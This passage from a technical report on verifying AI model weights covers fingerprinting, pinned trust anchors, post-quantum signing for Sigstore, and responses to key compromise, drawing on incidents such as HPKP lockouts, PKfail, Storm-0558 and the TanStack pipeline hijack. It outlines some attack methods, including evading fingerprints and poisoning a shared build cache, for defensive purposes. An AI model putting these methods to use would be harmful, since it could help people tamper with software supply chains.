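where $x_i$ is the sample from parent $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its share. The parents are often fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so their samples are almost identical and hard to separate. Subtracting the base model's sample from all the others leaves only the changes from fine-tuning, which usually differ much more. For one merge with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, this method gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The user has to supply a list of possible parents, however, and the shares can be misleading if the true parent is missing from it.

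Finding a model's parents does not show that its weights are safe. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original, where 1 means that the sampled weights point in exactly the same direction. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B scored higher against its own parent, at 0.9998, although it had been deliberately retrained and the Mistral copy had only been quantised. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that, at 4 bits and below, their tool cannot reliably tell a quantised copy from a light fine-tune.

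Better fingerprints do not solve this, because they are designed to be unaffected by modifications. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older weight-based methods gave much lower scores for some fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, while its own method's scores stayed close to 1 for all of them. That makes the new method better for finding a model's origin but even less useful for detecting tampering. In *SELF* (2025), a fingerprint still matched Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's performance.

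Fingerprints are more useful when a developer wants to show that somebody else's model came from its own. In 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir describe even a strong match as statistical consistency, not proof. Their method also cannot detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's answers without copying its weights.

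A determined copier can also hide a model's resemblance to its source. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues designed attacks that completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the models useful. So a model that matches may still have been tampered with, and the lack of a match does not prove that a model is original.

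## Pinned trust anchors and the cost of fixing them

Pinning means configuring a verifier to accept only one specified digest, key, certificate authority (CA) or identity. Unlike a fingerprint, a pinned digest allows no changes to the weights. Pinning protects against substitution as long as the pinned value stays correct. But keys get lost, staff change and algorithms weaken, so someone eventually has to replace the value.

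How often verifiers need updating depends on whether the pinned value can certify other keys. The UAPI Group, which writes specifications for Linux systems, makes this distinction in *UAPI.11 File Hierarchy for the Verification of OS Artifacts (VOA)*. Some signing tools use a plain set of trusted keys, while others use trust anchors, which can certify new keys without an update to every verifier.

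### What can be pinned

| Pinned value | What an attacker must do | What a legitimate change requires | How long a mistake lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| File digest | Change the verifier's configuration, or find another file with the same digest | A new digest in every verifier, for every release | Until the operator edits the configuration |
| Signer's key | Steal or misuse the private key | A new public key in every verifier | Until every operator replaces the key |
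| Certificate authority | Obtain a certificate in the signer's name, or steal a certified key or the CA's own key | Nothing for a new signing key, but a new root certificate for a new CA | Until operators replace the root |
| Login identity | Take over the account, the identity provider or the CA that relies on it | A new name in every verifier when the account or workflow changes | Until every operator corrects the name |
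| Key burned into hardware | Steal the private key, or replace the hardware | New hardware | As long as the device is in use |

A pinned digest gives the strictest check. Someone who steals the developer's key can't get a new model onto a server that accepts only one digest, but the operator has to update the pinned digest at every release.

Pinning a login identity takes less work, but verification can then fail for reasons unrelated to security. When a GitHub workflow signs a model, the identity shown in Sigstore's documentation includes the workflow file's path and the branch name. If the developer renames the file or the branch, verification fails for everyone who pinned the old identity.

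A key in hardware underlies all the others because it protects the software that starts the machine. Intel Boot Guard, for example, anchors the startup check in the processor hardware. In 2023, researchers at the firmware security company Binarly found leaked Boot Guard private keys in use on production devices, according to the company's report *PKfail*. Intel had distributed the keys in its reference code, and the problem affected several manufacturers. A software update cannot replace a key physically fixed in a chip.

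### How the first anchor reaches the verifier

Many trust anchors come with software. Mozilla, for example, builds the root certificate for Firefox add-ons into the browser. Users then trust whoever supplied the program, and a new anchor usually requires a new version of the program.

A verifier can also trust the first key it receives and accept only that key from then on, which stops later substitutions. But an attacker who controls the first contact can get their own key pinned, and the verifier will then reject the real developer's key as a forgery. Users who download NVIDIA's certificate from its model catalogue along with their first model face this risk.

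Administrators can instead install the anchor by hand, after comparing its digest with one they obtained through a separate route. This is the safest way to start if the route really is separate. But a company with hundreds of servers will probably distribute the anchor with a configuration system, and anyone who controls that system can replace the anchor.

Sigstore's programs combine a shipped anchor with later updates. They use The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing signed updates, which Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, lists as the component that delivers Sigstore's trust root. In outline, a program obtains its keys as follows:

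1. It starts with a root file that came with the software and names the keys that may approve changes.
2. It downloads any newer root files and accepts each one only if enough of the previous keyholders have signed it.
3. It uses the latest root file to check a second file, the trusted root, which lists the current public keys of Sigstore's certificate authority, logs and timestamping services.
4. It uses those keys to verify the signature on the model.

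An air-gapped model server (one with no outside network connection) can't do the downloads in steps 2 and 3. An administrator has to run those steps on a connected machine, record the digest of the resulting trusted root, carry the file across and check the digest again before installing it. Sigstore's model-signing program accepts such a file through its `--trust_config` option. The option is meant for private Sigstore instances, but Sigstore also publishes an example configuration for its public services.

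The administrator has to repeat this regularly because an outdated copy can fail in two ways. If Sigstore has introduced a new log key, the server rejects valid new signatures, and somebody will notice. If Sigstore has withdrawn a key, the server keeps accepting signatures that depend on it, without any error. This second failure is more dangerous, and an administrator who updates the file only after seeing an error will miss it.

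### Who may override an anchor

The difficulty with fixed anchors can be put as an argument:

1. If nobody can change an anchor, an attacker cannot change it.
2. The operator cannot change it either, so a lost key or a configuration error lasts as long as the verifier does.
3. To avoid this, the operator has to give somebody the power to override the anchor.
4. The verifier needs a way to recognise that person's instructions, such as a second key that it already accepts. That key is another anchor.
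5. If nobody can change the second anchor, step 2 applies to it. If somebody can, steps 3 and 4 apply again.

Any chain of overrides is finite, so every system has at least one anchor that it cannot repair from within. If that anchor fails, recovery requires something from outside the system, such as a technician with physical access or a new copy of the software. Some designs are still better than others, because an override can be much harder to misuse than the anchor it replaces.

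HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) let a website tell browsers to accept only certain keys for a set period. *Fixing HPKP with Pin Revocation* (Ristić, 2017) proposed a way for a website to recover after its pins had locked out visitors. Ristić rejected a special revocation key because the website could lose that key as well. He suggested tying each pin to the certificate that the browser had seen when it stored the pin. The website could then cancel the pin by asking its certificate authority (CA) to revoke that certificate.

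This gave the CA power over the pins. A dishonest CA could report a certificate as revoked to a single victim, and nobody else would notice. Ristić proposed using two CAs in different legal jurisdictions, so that an attacker would need both to cooperate. He conceded that his version was weaker against attackers than the original, but defended it because it let website operators recover from mistakes.

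Requiring several keyholders to approve a change has a similar effect. One stolen key is not enough to approve a change, and the other holders can still act if one is unavailable. But so many holders may lose their keys that the rest can't approve anything, and a false story about an emergency may convince all of them to approve a harmful change.

A delay gives the real operator time to notice and cancel a fraudulent change. But a two-day delay also holds up an urgent repair for two days. If the operator can skip the delay in an emergency, an attacker will try to use the emergency procedure.

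Public logging makes an improper override visible without slowing down a proper one. In the discussion of Chrome's plan to drop HPKP, one participant pointed out that a response takes time because the site's owner must receive an alert, contact the CA, and then wait for the revocation to reach browsers. Another doubted that anybody would watch the logs for small websites. Even large companies can miss an entry. Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* describes how the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's internet address service. Cloudflare's alerts missed them, and an outside researcher reported the problem in September 2025.

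A spare key pinned in advance avoids the need for an override when the main key is lost. The operator keeps the spare offline until it is needed. It doesn't help if the operator loses both keys, or if both use an algorithm that becomes weak. HPKP required at least one spare, but one website still locked out most of its readers.

The three failures below come from web certificates and ordinary software, where the mechanisms are much the same as for model signing. There is no documented case of a pinned model-signing key failing in these ways.

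### Browser key pinning and its withdrawal

From 21 to 25 October 2016, *Smashing Magazine*, a website for web designers, was unavailable to most of its visitors. Biilmann explains in *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* that the site had told browsers to accept only three listed keys for the next 365 days. When its certificate was about to expire, the site obtained one with a new key, but added that key to the list only when it began using the certificate. Browsers that had stored the old list rejected the new certificate, so they never accepted the new list either.

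The site could not go back to its old certificate because it had expired. The new list still included the other two keys from the old list, but the new certificate matched neither. According to The SSL Store's *Industry Experts Agree*, the web host had kept the old private key and could get another certificate for it. Browsers accepted that certificate because HPKP pinned keys rather than certificates. If the host had deleted the key, some readers could have been locked out for up to a year.

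The site got the timing wrong. Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016) points out that a website must always offer at least one key that matches what it told all its earlier visitors, so it has to list a new key long before using it. Biilmann also advised a pinning period short enough for the site to survive an error, but visitors who stay away longer than that period lose their protection.

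An attacker who briefly obtained a fraudulent certificate for a site could also pin their own keys in visitors' browsers and demand a ransom. Helme calls this attack RansomPKP in *I'm giving up on HPKP*. Even sites that had never used pinning were at risk, although Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, knew of no confirmed or rumoured case.

Palmer's proposal for Chrome cites an August 2016 count that found HPKP on only 375 of the million most popular websites. He argued that site operators had trouble choosing reliable keys, because browsers differ in which CAs they trust and CAs rearrange their own certificates. He recommended certificate logs instead, since they let a site recover from errors. Chrome deprecated HPKP in version 67 and removed it in version 72, according to Medley's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72*.

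Chrome kept its built-in pins for longer. These covered Google's own sites and a few others, including Facebook, Dropbox and Tor. One participant in the discussion found it inconsistent to keep them while removing the public version. However, Google can correct a wrong built-in pin by updating the browser, whereas a website can't send a correction to a browser that refuses to connect to it. Pinning is much less dangerous when whoever sets the pin also controls a separate channel for changing it.

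### The expired Firefox certificate

Mozilla had such a channel in 2019 and needed to use it. Firefox accepts only add-ons whose signatures lead back to Mozilla's built-in root certificate. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on the same intermediate certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May. Firefox rechecks each user's add-ons about once a day, so they stopped working over the following hours. Millions of users lost add-ons, even though there had been no attack.

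Mozilla had known the expiry date since it issued the certificate two years earlier. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) found in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that the teams who produced the signatures believed Firefox ignored the dates on signing certificates. This was true of the certificates for individual add-ons, because Mozilla had switched off that check after a previous outage. Firefox still checked the date of the intermediate certificate, and no test covered its expiry.

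Mozilla issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so the existing signatures were valid under the new certificate and Firefox only had to find it. Re-signing every add-on would have taken too long and would not have reached add-ons that users had installed from elsewhere. Mozilla delivered the certificate inside a special add-on, which it signed with the new certificate so that Firefox would run it.

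The root key was in an offline hardware device, so an engineer had to drive to Mozilla's secure site to use it. After several failed attempts to issue the right certificate, Mozilla released the fix less than nine hours after the team began work, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Mozilla sent it through a system for running experiments because browsers checked that system every 6 hours and the ordinary update service only every 12.

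The experiment system did not reach Firefox on Android, very old versions, or users who had turned off data collection. It also failed for users behind proxies that intercept encrypted traffic. Firefox pins the keys for its add-on installation service and the proxies present different ones, so one pin blocked the repair of another. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) reports that Mozilla eventually released eight versions of the special add-on and six small updates to Firefox. The last fix went out on 24 May.

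*Smashing Magazine* and Mozilla recovered by issuing a new certificate for an old key. This works only if the operator still has the key and nobody else does. The recovery would have failed if the pin had been a digest of the old certificate, because a new certificate has a different digest even when the key is the same.

A company that checks models with long-lived certificates could have a similar outage. It should find out whether its software compares a certificate's dates with the current date or with the time of signing. Sigstore's keyless method avoids the problem by using the time of signing.

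### Test keys in finished computers

The Secure Boot failure that Binarly named PKfail went unnoticed for much longer. Secure Boot lets a computer run only approved software as it starts. Its main key, the Platform Key, authorises changes to a second set of keys, which control the lists of approved and forbidden software. Anyone with the private half of the Platform Key can therefore approve malicious startup software.

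American Megatrends International (AMI), a firmware company, supplied computer manufacturers with test keys that it expected them to replace before sale. Many left the keys in, even though the certificates contained phrases such as "DO NOT TRUST". CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that no automatic check stopped a test key from reaching a finished product.

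Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* reports that somebody working for several manufacturers published the private half of one test key on GitHub in December 2022. Binarly found that only a four-character password protected the file.

In 2024, Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found untrusted Platform Keys in more than 10% of them. Those images dated from May 2012 to June 2024, covered almost 900 devices and contained 22 different untrusted keys. Users later uploaded 10,095 images to Binarly's free public scanner, and 791 (7.8%) had an untrusted key. Neither collection is a random sample of computers in use, and researchers had not found the private half of every one of the 22 keys, but both results suggest the problem is widespread.

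Unlike a key in a chip, the Platform Key can be replaced. Owners can install new firmware from the manufacturer or change the key directly with a tool released by Microsoft and its partners. Repairs varied by vendor. Supermicro told CERT/CC that it had fixed its latest firmware, while Intel replied that it no longer supported the affected products. In January 2025, CERT/CC still listed the status of nine of the fifteen vendors as unknown.

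A wrong trust anchor can go unnoticed for twelve years because it produces no errors. Legitimate programs start normally, and so do malicious ones. For model signing, the closest equivalent would be an example key copied from a tutorial into a production server. A simple precaution is to have the server refuse to start if it finds a key on a list of known test keys.

### A model server that needs an urgent fix

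Suppose the company's server loads a model only if its manifest has the digest $d_1$. The developer then discovers that the chat template lets a user's message pass as an instruction from the operator, so the developer corrects the template and releases a new manifest with the digest $d_2$. The server rejects the corrected release even though the weights are the same.

The quickest fix is for an administrator to replace $d_1$ with $d_2$. This gives everyone who can edit the configuration authority over the model. It also gives attackers a reason to fake emergencies, so the administrator must not take $d_2$ from the model's own page.

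The company could instead pin the developer's key. The server would then accept the fix without a configuration change, but it would also accept anything a thief signed with that key. It would also need a minimum version number to reject the flawed release.

A spare pin helps with keys but is of little use here. An operator can create a spare key years in advance, but nobody can know the digest of a fixed release before the developer has made it. The company can instead pin a fallback in advance, such as an older release that does not have the flaw or a different model that it has already tested.

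A reasonable design is to keep the digest pin on the server and use a separate deployment service to change it:

1. The deployment service holds the developer's key or login identity as its own pin, and verifies the signature on the new manifest.
2. Two people approve the change after confirming the announcement through another channel.
3. The service adds $d_2$ to the servers' configuration, and the servers load the corrected model.
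4. The service removes $d_1$, so that an intruder cannot bring back the flawed version.

An intruder in the storage system still cannot change the model, and a thief with the developer's key must also get past two people. The deployment service is now the override, and the company must protect that service's own trust anchor. This arrangement helps because few people need access to the service, and the service can log every change.

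The approval doesn't have to add much to the total delay. In Kliukovkin's test, downloading a 140 GB model took 37 minutes, so two people who respond promptly could give their approval during the download. A server that runs a quantised copy may wait longer, because somebody has to produce and check a new copy first.

Emergency procedures also need practice. Saint-Andre and Miller recommended testing Firefox on machines with their clocks set to future dates, which would have revealed the certificate problem. The company could test its model servers the same way, and occasionally send a harmless new release through the emergency procedure. Removing the pins would save this work but has its own risks, as OpenAI found in 2026 with an unpinned software dependency.

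### When the algorithm ages

A pinned key can also fail without any theft or mistake. Most current signatures use RSA or elliptic curves, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, which every verifier holds. No existing computer can do this, but Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) notes that software signed today may stay in use for 20 years, while its signature may become untrustworthy within 10. A pinned SHA-256 digest should last longer, because quantum computers are a much smaller threat to hash functions.

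In August 2024, NIST published standards for two replacement signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Sigstore (2025) summarises the official US dates for moving to post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to resist quantum computers:

| Document | Date | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8547 (draft of November 2024) | 2030 | Existing algorithms deprecated |
| NIST IR 8547 (draft of November 2024) | 2035 | Existing algorithms disallowed |
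| CNSSP 15 (policy for US national security systems) | 1 January 2027 | New algorithms required in new products and services |
| CNSSP 15 (policy for US national security systems) | 31 December 2031 | New algorithms mandatory for all protocol use |

*Future-proofing data integrity* (Etemad, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the US government had announced updated timelines for its departments and agencies. Organisations bound by federal rules therefore also need to check the new timelines. CNSSP 15 does not bind private model developers, but those that sell to the government may have to meet the policy's dates.

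Developers can already create and store post-quantum keys, but verification software is further behind. AWS (2025) added ML-DSA to its key-management service in June 2025 and recommended it particularly for firmware and application signatures that are hard to update after deployment. Google's cloud service now offers ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

OMS should not need a new format, because it wraps its manifest in DSSE, an envelope that Encryption Consulting says works with any signature algorithm. The programs that sign and verify need to change, however. The documentation for version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's model-signing program, released in October 2025, describes only elliptic-curve keys.

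Sigstore originally fixed one elliptic-curve algorithm throughout most of its system because allowing a choice of algorithms has often created security holes. For example, some programs that check JSON Web Tokens, a common format for login tokens, used whatever algorithm was specified in the token. An attacker could enter "none", and the program would accept the token without a signature. Trail of Bits and the Sigstore community therefore built a list of permitted combinations of signature and hash function. The verifier's configuration, not the signed file, determines which combinations to accept.

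The list now includes ML-DSA, and Trail of Bits has written an implementation, but this is only groundwork for the migration. Signature size is one obstacle. Conner gives 3,309 bytes for an ML-DSA-65 signature, compared with about 72 for the usual elliptic-curve signature. The difference matters a great deal for a public log that stores millions of signatures, but hardly at all for somebody downloading a 140 GB model with one signature on its manifest.

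*Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, Hayden-IO's proposal on Sigstore's issue tracker, would protect the log first by adding an ML-DSA signature to each checkpoint, the log's signed statement of its current root. An attacker who broke a CA key would still have to log any forged certificates, but one who also broke the log's key could hide them from everyone except the victim.

Those checkpoints would also help preserve older signatures. Once somebody breaks the old algorithm, Sigstore could choose a position in the log after which verifiers accept only post-quantum signatures. Earlier entries would remain acceptable if a checkpoint with a valid ML-DSA signature covers them, because this shows they were in the log before the break. Until then, the public log would not accept post-quantum signatures on models or other files, because of the size of the signatures.

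Conner, an engineer at Red Hat, presented working demonstrations of three designs in May 2026:

| Design | What gains post-quantum protection | Size of the signature bundle | Existing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Sigstore | Nothing | 6.5 KB | Work |
| Second signature on log records | The log | 16.9 KB | Work |
| Second signature in every certificate | Certificates | 43.6 KB | Work, but ignore the new signature |
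| One signature for a batch of certificates in a hash tree | Certificates | 15.1 KB | Must all be updated |

The log design can be combined with either certificate design, but even then the signature on the model stays vulnerable unless the signer also uses a post-quantum key. Conner listed the choice of design and the timetable as open questions. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* describes a more radical plan that would reduce the verification data to little more than a signed checkpoint.

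Sigstore has also not settled how users will specify which signatures they require. If a bundle contains an old signature and a post-quantum one, and the verifier accepts either, an attacker who can forge the old signature can remove the post-quantum one. To prevent this, the verifier must require the post-quantum signature, which it can do only after it has received the new public key.

A signature from the old key can authenticate the new one, but only while nobody can forge the old key's signatures. After that, a verifier cannot distinguish the real new key from an attacker's. Air-gapped servers therefore need their new anchors before the old algorithm is broken, and devices with a key burned into the chip will need replacing if they cannot store a second key.

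## What counts as key compromise and which old signatures survive it

A signing key counts as compromised once its owner no longer has good reason to believe that nobody else can sign with it. This definition does not require proof of theft, because a thief can copy a key, often without leaving a trace. It also covers attacks in which nobody copies the key, such as when an intruder gets the owner's signing service to sign a malicious file.

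Owners still have to judge when their confidence in a key is no longer justified. Waiting for proof gives a thief more time to sign, but replacing the key at every rumour means users have to update their verifiers each time. Users may then get used to accepting new keys without checking them, which an attacker can exploit by announcing a key of their own.

### Kinds of compromise

Replacing the key is the usual response, but how much it repairs depends on what the attacker has:

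| Kind of compromise | What the attacker can do | Does a new key repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Sign anything until verifiers reject the key | Yes, for later signatures, if the owner also closes the route the thief used |
| Signing service tricked into signing | Get signatures on chosen files without taking the key | No, because the service will sign the same requests with the new key |
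| Key too weak from birth | Calculate the private key from the public key | Yes, if the new key comes from a sound generator |
| Hijacked login or build pipeline | Get short-lived certificates in the owner's name | No, because there is no long-lived key to replace |
| Extracted hardware attestation key | Sign false claims about what the hardware ran | Only if the attacker cannot repeat the extraction |
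| Exposure without proof of theft | Possibly everything a thief could do | Yes, on the same terms as for a stolen key |

The owner of a signing key cannot always tell whether an intruder copied the key or only used it on the machine that held it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recalls the case of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. Intruders broke into it in 2011 and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. A forged certificate looks the same either way, but only an intruder with a copy of the key can keep signing after losing access to the machine. An owner who can't tell which happened therefore has to secure the signing service and replace the key.

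Weak keys usually come from faulty random number generators. If the generator allows only a million different keys, an attacker can generate all of them and find the one that matches the public key. A 2026 case involved the certificate authority eMudhra.

A key is exposed when an intruder has reached a place where it was stored, but nobody knows whether they took it. OpenAI replaced its app-signing certificates in May 2026 because of such an exposure, although it had found no misuse, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

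### A stolen key: Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The group, which investigators link to China, used a Microsoft key from 2016 to forge login tokens, signed statements that a user has already logged in. The official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The case involved tokens rather than signed files, and there is no documented theft of a model-signing key.

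The board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, from an insider who stole the key at its creation to an attacker with a quantum computer. In September 2023, it publicly named a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails, as the most probable source. But it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the board so in November and corrected the public statement in March 2024. Microsoft also suspects a link to the same group's 2021 intrusion into its corporate network, but has produced no specific evidence.

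Two other failures made the stolen key more useful. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed, and later that year stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after an outage linked to the manual procedure. Microsoft had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let the attackers use it to access business and government accounts too. The equivalent mistake for a model would be letting a production server accept models signed with the key a developer uses for test builds.

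Invalidating the key seems to have worked. Microsoft saw the group turn to phishing almost immediately to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests the group had no other way in. But Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key, so it could not show that the next key was safe from the same method. The board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys.

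Microsoft could cancel every token signed with the old key and make users log in again. A model developer whose key is stolen has a harder problem, because users may still depend on models it signed years ago.

### A hijacked pipeline: TanStack

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications, distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, without stealing any long-lived npm credential. traeai's *Postmortem*, a repost of TanStack's own report, describes how:

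1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated workflow ran the proposed code to measure its size, and gave it access to a cache that other workflows shared.
2. The attacker's code put altered files in the cache at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later, the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, but the altered files stayed in the cache.
3. At 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated change. This started the release workflow, which loaded the files from the cache.
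4. The malicious code read a login token from the memory of the build machine. npm accepted this token as proof that it was dealing with TanStack's release workflow, so the code could upload packages directly. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed.

The malware also searched for credentials on the machines of people who installed the packages, and used any it found to spread to other publishers. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) counts more than 170 affected packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, all of which were software rather than model weights.

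SLSA and an analysis by a security company, Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026), both state that the malicious packages had cryptographically valid provenance records. TanStack's report confirms that the uploads used the project's real identity, but neither it nor the security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), says whether the packages had such records. Valid records fit TanStack's account, because anyone holding the token could use it to get a signing certificate from Sigstore.

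According to SLSA, the records named the right repository, workflow and branch, and were accurate because the malicious code ran there. A user who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the packages. Snyk advises projects to limit publishing to one workflow and one branch, but this would not have stopped an attacker already inside that workflow on that branch.

Snyk and others described the records as SLSA Build Level 3. The SLSA project says that npm's records meet only Level 2 and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but TanStack's account supports the second claim, because the attack depended on a shared cache and on a token that the build could read, and Level 3 forbids both. A Level 3 platform would still build malicious code if a maintainer approved it.

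TanStack had to clear the caches and change the workflow. Replacing the signing key would not have helped, because every release already gets a new one. A developer who signs models keylessly from an automated pipeline could face the same attack, and would have to repair the pipeline before trusting its next signature.

### Extracted attestation keys

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted keys from processors that cloud companies use for confidential computing. These keys sign hardware attestations. The extractions were demonstrations and did not target an AI service.

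With such a key, a trainer or operator could run any program on an ordinary machine and still produce an attestation that verifies. The trainer could hide undeclared data, and the operator could hide that it was running a cheaper model.

The manufacturer can tell verifiers to reject the extracted key and can certify a new one for the same processor. But if the weakness is physical, whoever has the machine can extract the new key too. Preventing this requires different hardware, or a data centre whose operator the verifier trusts to keep attackers away from the machines.

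Attestations made before researchers published their attack are also in doubt, because a trainer who owned the machine could have secretly extracted the key earlier.

### Dating an old signature

Suppose a thief copies a developer's key on day 10, and the developer discovers the theft on day 40. A user has a model whose signature is dated day 5. If that date is correct, the signature is the developer's, because the thief did not yet have the key.

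The date in the signature is no evidence of this. The signer writes it, and a thief can set a computer's clock to day 5 or simply enter that date. The user needs evidence from somebody who doesn't depend on the developer's key, such as a timestamping service or a public log. Four signatures could reach the user:

| Who signed | Date the signer claims | Independent evidence | Should the user accept it on day 41? |
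|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Day 5 | Timestamp from day 5 | Yes |
| Developer | Day 5 | None | No |
| Thief | Day 5 | Timestamp from day 20, or none | No |
| Developer | Day 25 | Timestamp from day 25 | No |

The developer's signature without a timestamp is genuine, but the user can't distinguish it from the thief's. Getting a timestamp on day 41 wouldn't help, because it would show only that the signature existed by then. The evidence has to date from before the theft, so developers need to collect it for every release.

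The signature from day 25 is also genuine, but by then the thief could have made one just like it. Everything the developer signed between day 10 and day 40 therefore needs a new signature from a new key. If $t_{\text{evidence}}$ is the time in the independent evidence and $t_{\text{theft}}$ is the earliest time the thief could have had the key, the user should accept a signature only if

$$t_{\text{evidence}} < t_{\text{theft}}$$

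The TanStack case shows that this can work well when the times are known. The OSV advisory told users to go back to versions published before 19:00 UTC on 11 May. For most affected packages, the last good version dated from 15 March. Although the attacker could publish as TanStack, they could not change npm's record of when it received each version.

A user may also have their own evidence. A company that verified the model on day 7 and recorded its digest can check the file against that digest on day 41 without needing the signature.

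### Trusted timestamps

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, defines how a program requests a timestamp and what it gets back. For a signed model, the procedure is:

1. The developer's program signs the manifest, which gives the signature $\sigma$.
2. It sends the digest $H(\sigma)$ to a timestamping service, usually with a random number.
3. The service adds the time $t$ from its own clock and signs the result with its own private key $sk_T$.
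4. The developer's program checks that the reply contains the right digest and random number, and stores it with the signature. The random number shows that the reply is not a copy of an older one.

In simplified form, the timestamp is

$$\tau = \text{Sign}(sk_T,\; H(\sigma) \,\|\, t)$$

A verifier recomputes $H(\sigma)$, checks the service's signature, and confirms that the service's certificate allows it to issue timestamps. These checks show that $\sigma$ existed no later than $t$. The service receives only a digest, not the model.

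The timestamp has to cover the signature, not just the model. Suppose the developer timestamped a flawed test build on day 5 and decided not to release it. A thief could sign that build on day 20 with the stolen key. The old timestamp would show that the file existed on day 5, and a careless verifier would conclude that the signature did too.

Timestamps make users depend on the timestamping service's key. A dishonest service, or a thief with its key, can sign any date, so if the key is stolen, all timestamps signed with it become doubtful, including the genuine ones. RFC 3161 suggests that a complete record of the timestamps issued could help to separate genuine ones from backdated ones, or that developers could get timestamps from two services. An attacker would then have to compromise both services to backdate a signature.

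An entry in a public log can also be evidence that a signature existed by a certain date. If a monitor saved the log's signed root on day 8 and the signature's entry is under that root, the signature existed by day 8, because the log's operator cannot insert a backdated entry under a root that an outsider has already saved.

### When the theft date is unknown

The rule above needs a date for the theft, and investigators often can't supply one. Microsoft's key is an example. If it had signed files instead of login tokens, users would have had three possible cutoffs, none of them satisfactory:

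| Cutoff | Reason for choosing it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft created the key | Users would have to reject every signature the key ever made |
| April 2021 | The intrusion that Microsoft suspects began | Microsoft has no specific evidence that the group took the key then |
| 15 May 2023 | First known access to the mailboxes | The group must have had the key earlier, and may have used it earlier |

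The published date in May 2023 is especially doubtful because it partly depends on how long Microsoft kept its logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, since companies commonly delete such logs after 30 days.

The safe cutoff is the last moment the owner can show the key was secure. If the owner can't show this for any time after the key was created, the cutoff is the creation date, and a timestamp isn't enough to justify trusting any old signature. The same applies to a key that was weak when it was created, because an attacker could have calculated the private key as soon as the public key was available.

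A developer with twenty releases can still compare each one with backups and build records that the thief could not have altered, then sign the genuine ones again with a new key. This is much harder when a pipeline has signed thousands of checkpoints.

Shorter key lifetimes also limit the damage. If a developer makes a new key every year and destroys the old one, a thief who breaks in later finds only the current key. Signatures from earlier years can still be trusted if their timestamps predate the destruction of the key that made them and no one copied that key before then. Keyless signing shortens the lifetime to minutes, but investigators may be unable to tell when an intruder first took over the signer's account.

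### Watching the log for misuse

In the three incidents discussed here in most detail, Microsoft, TanStack and Cloudflare all learned of the problem from outsiders. The US State Department noticed strange access to its mailboxes and alerted Microsoft. It could see this access because it had paid for a premium service that included the necessary logs. An outside researcher reported the TanStack packages at about 19:50, less than half an hour after the last malicious upload. TanStack had no alerts for its own releases, and considers itself lucky that the malware broke the tests, which made the attack easier to notice.

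Signers can find misuse themselves by comparing the entries under their name in a public log with a list of the releases they meant to sign. A developer who releases four models a year could do this by hand.

The comparison is harder for an automated pipeline, because false entries can look normal. In the TanStack case, the repository, workflow and branch were all correct, but the packages had appeared during two workflow runs that failed. SLSA argues that an alert for this would have caught the attack within minutes, but acknowledges that such an alert is not a complete defence, because an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce records that look right.

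Monitoring can also fail. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's internet address service. The certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare runs such logs itself, but it learned of them only around the start of September 2025. Cloudflare admits it should have caught them earlier.

Fina explained that it had issued the certificates for internal tests and entered the wrong address. Nobody had stolen a key, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. Fina has since revoked them all. An attacker would have needed a certificate's private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose devices trusted Fina.

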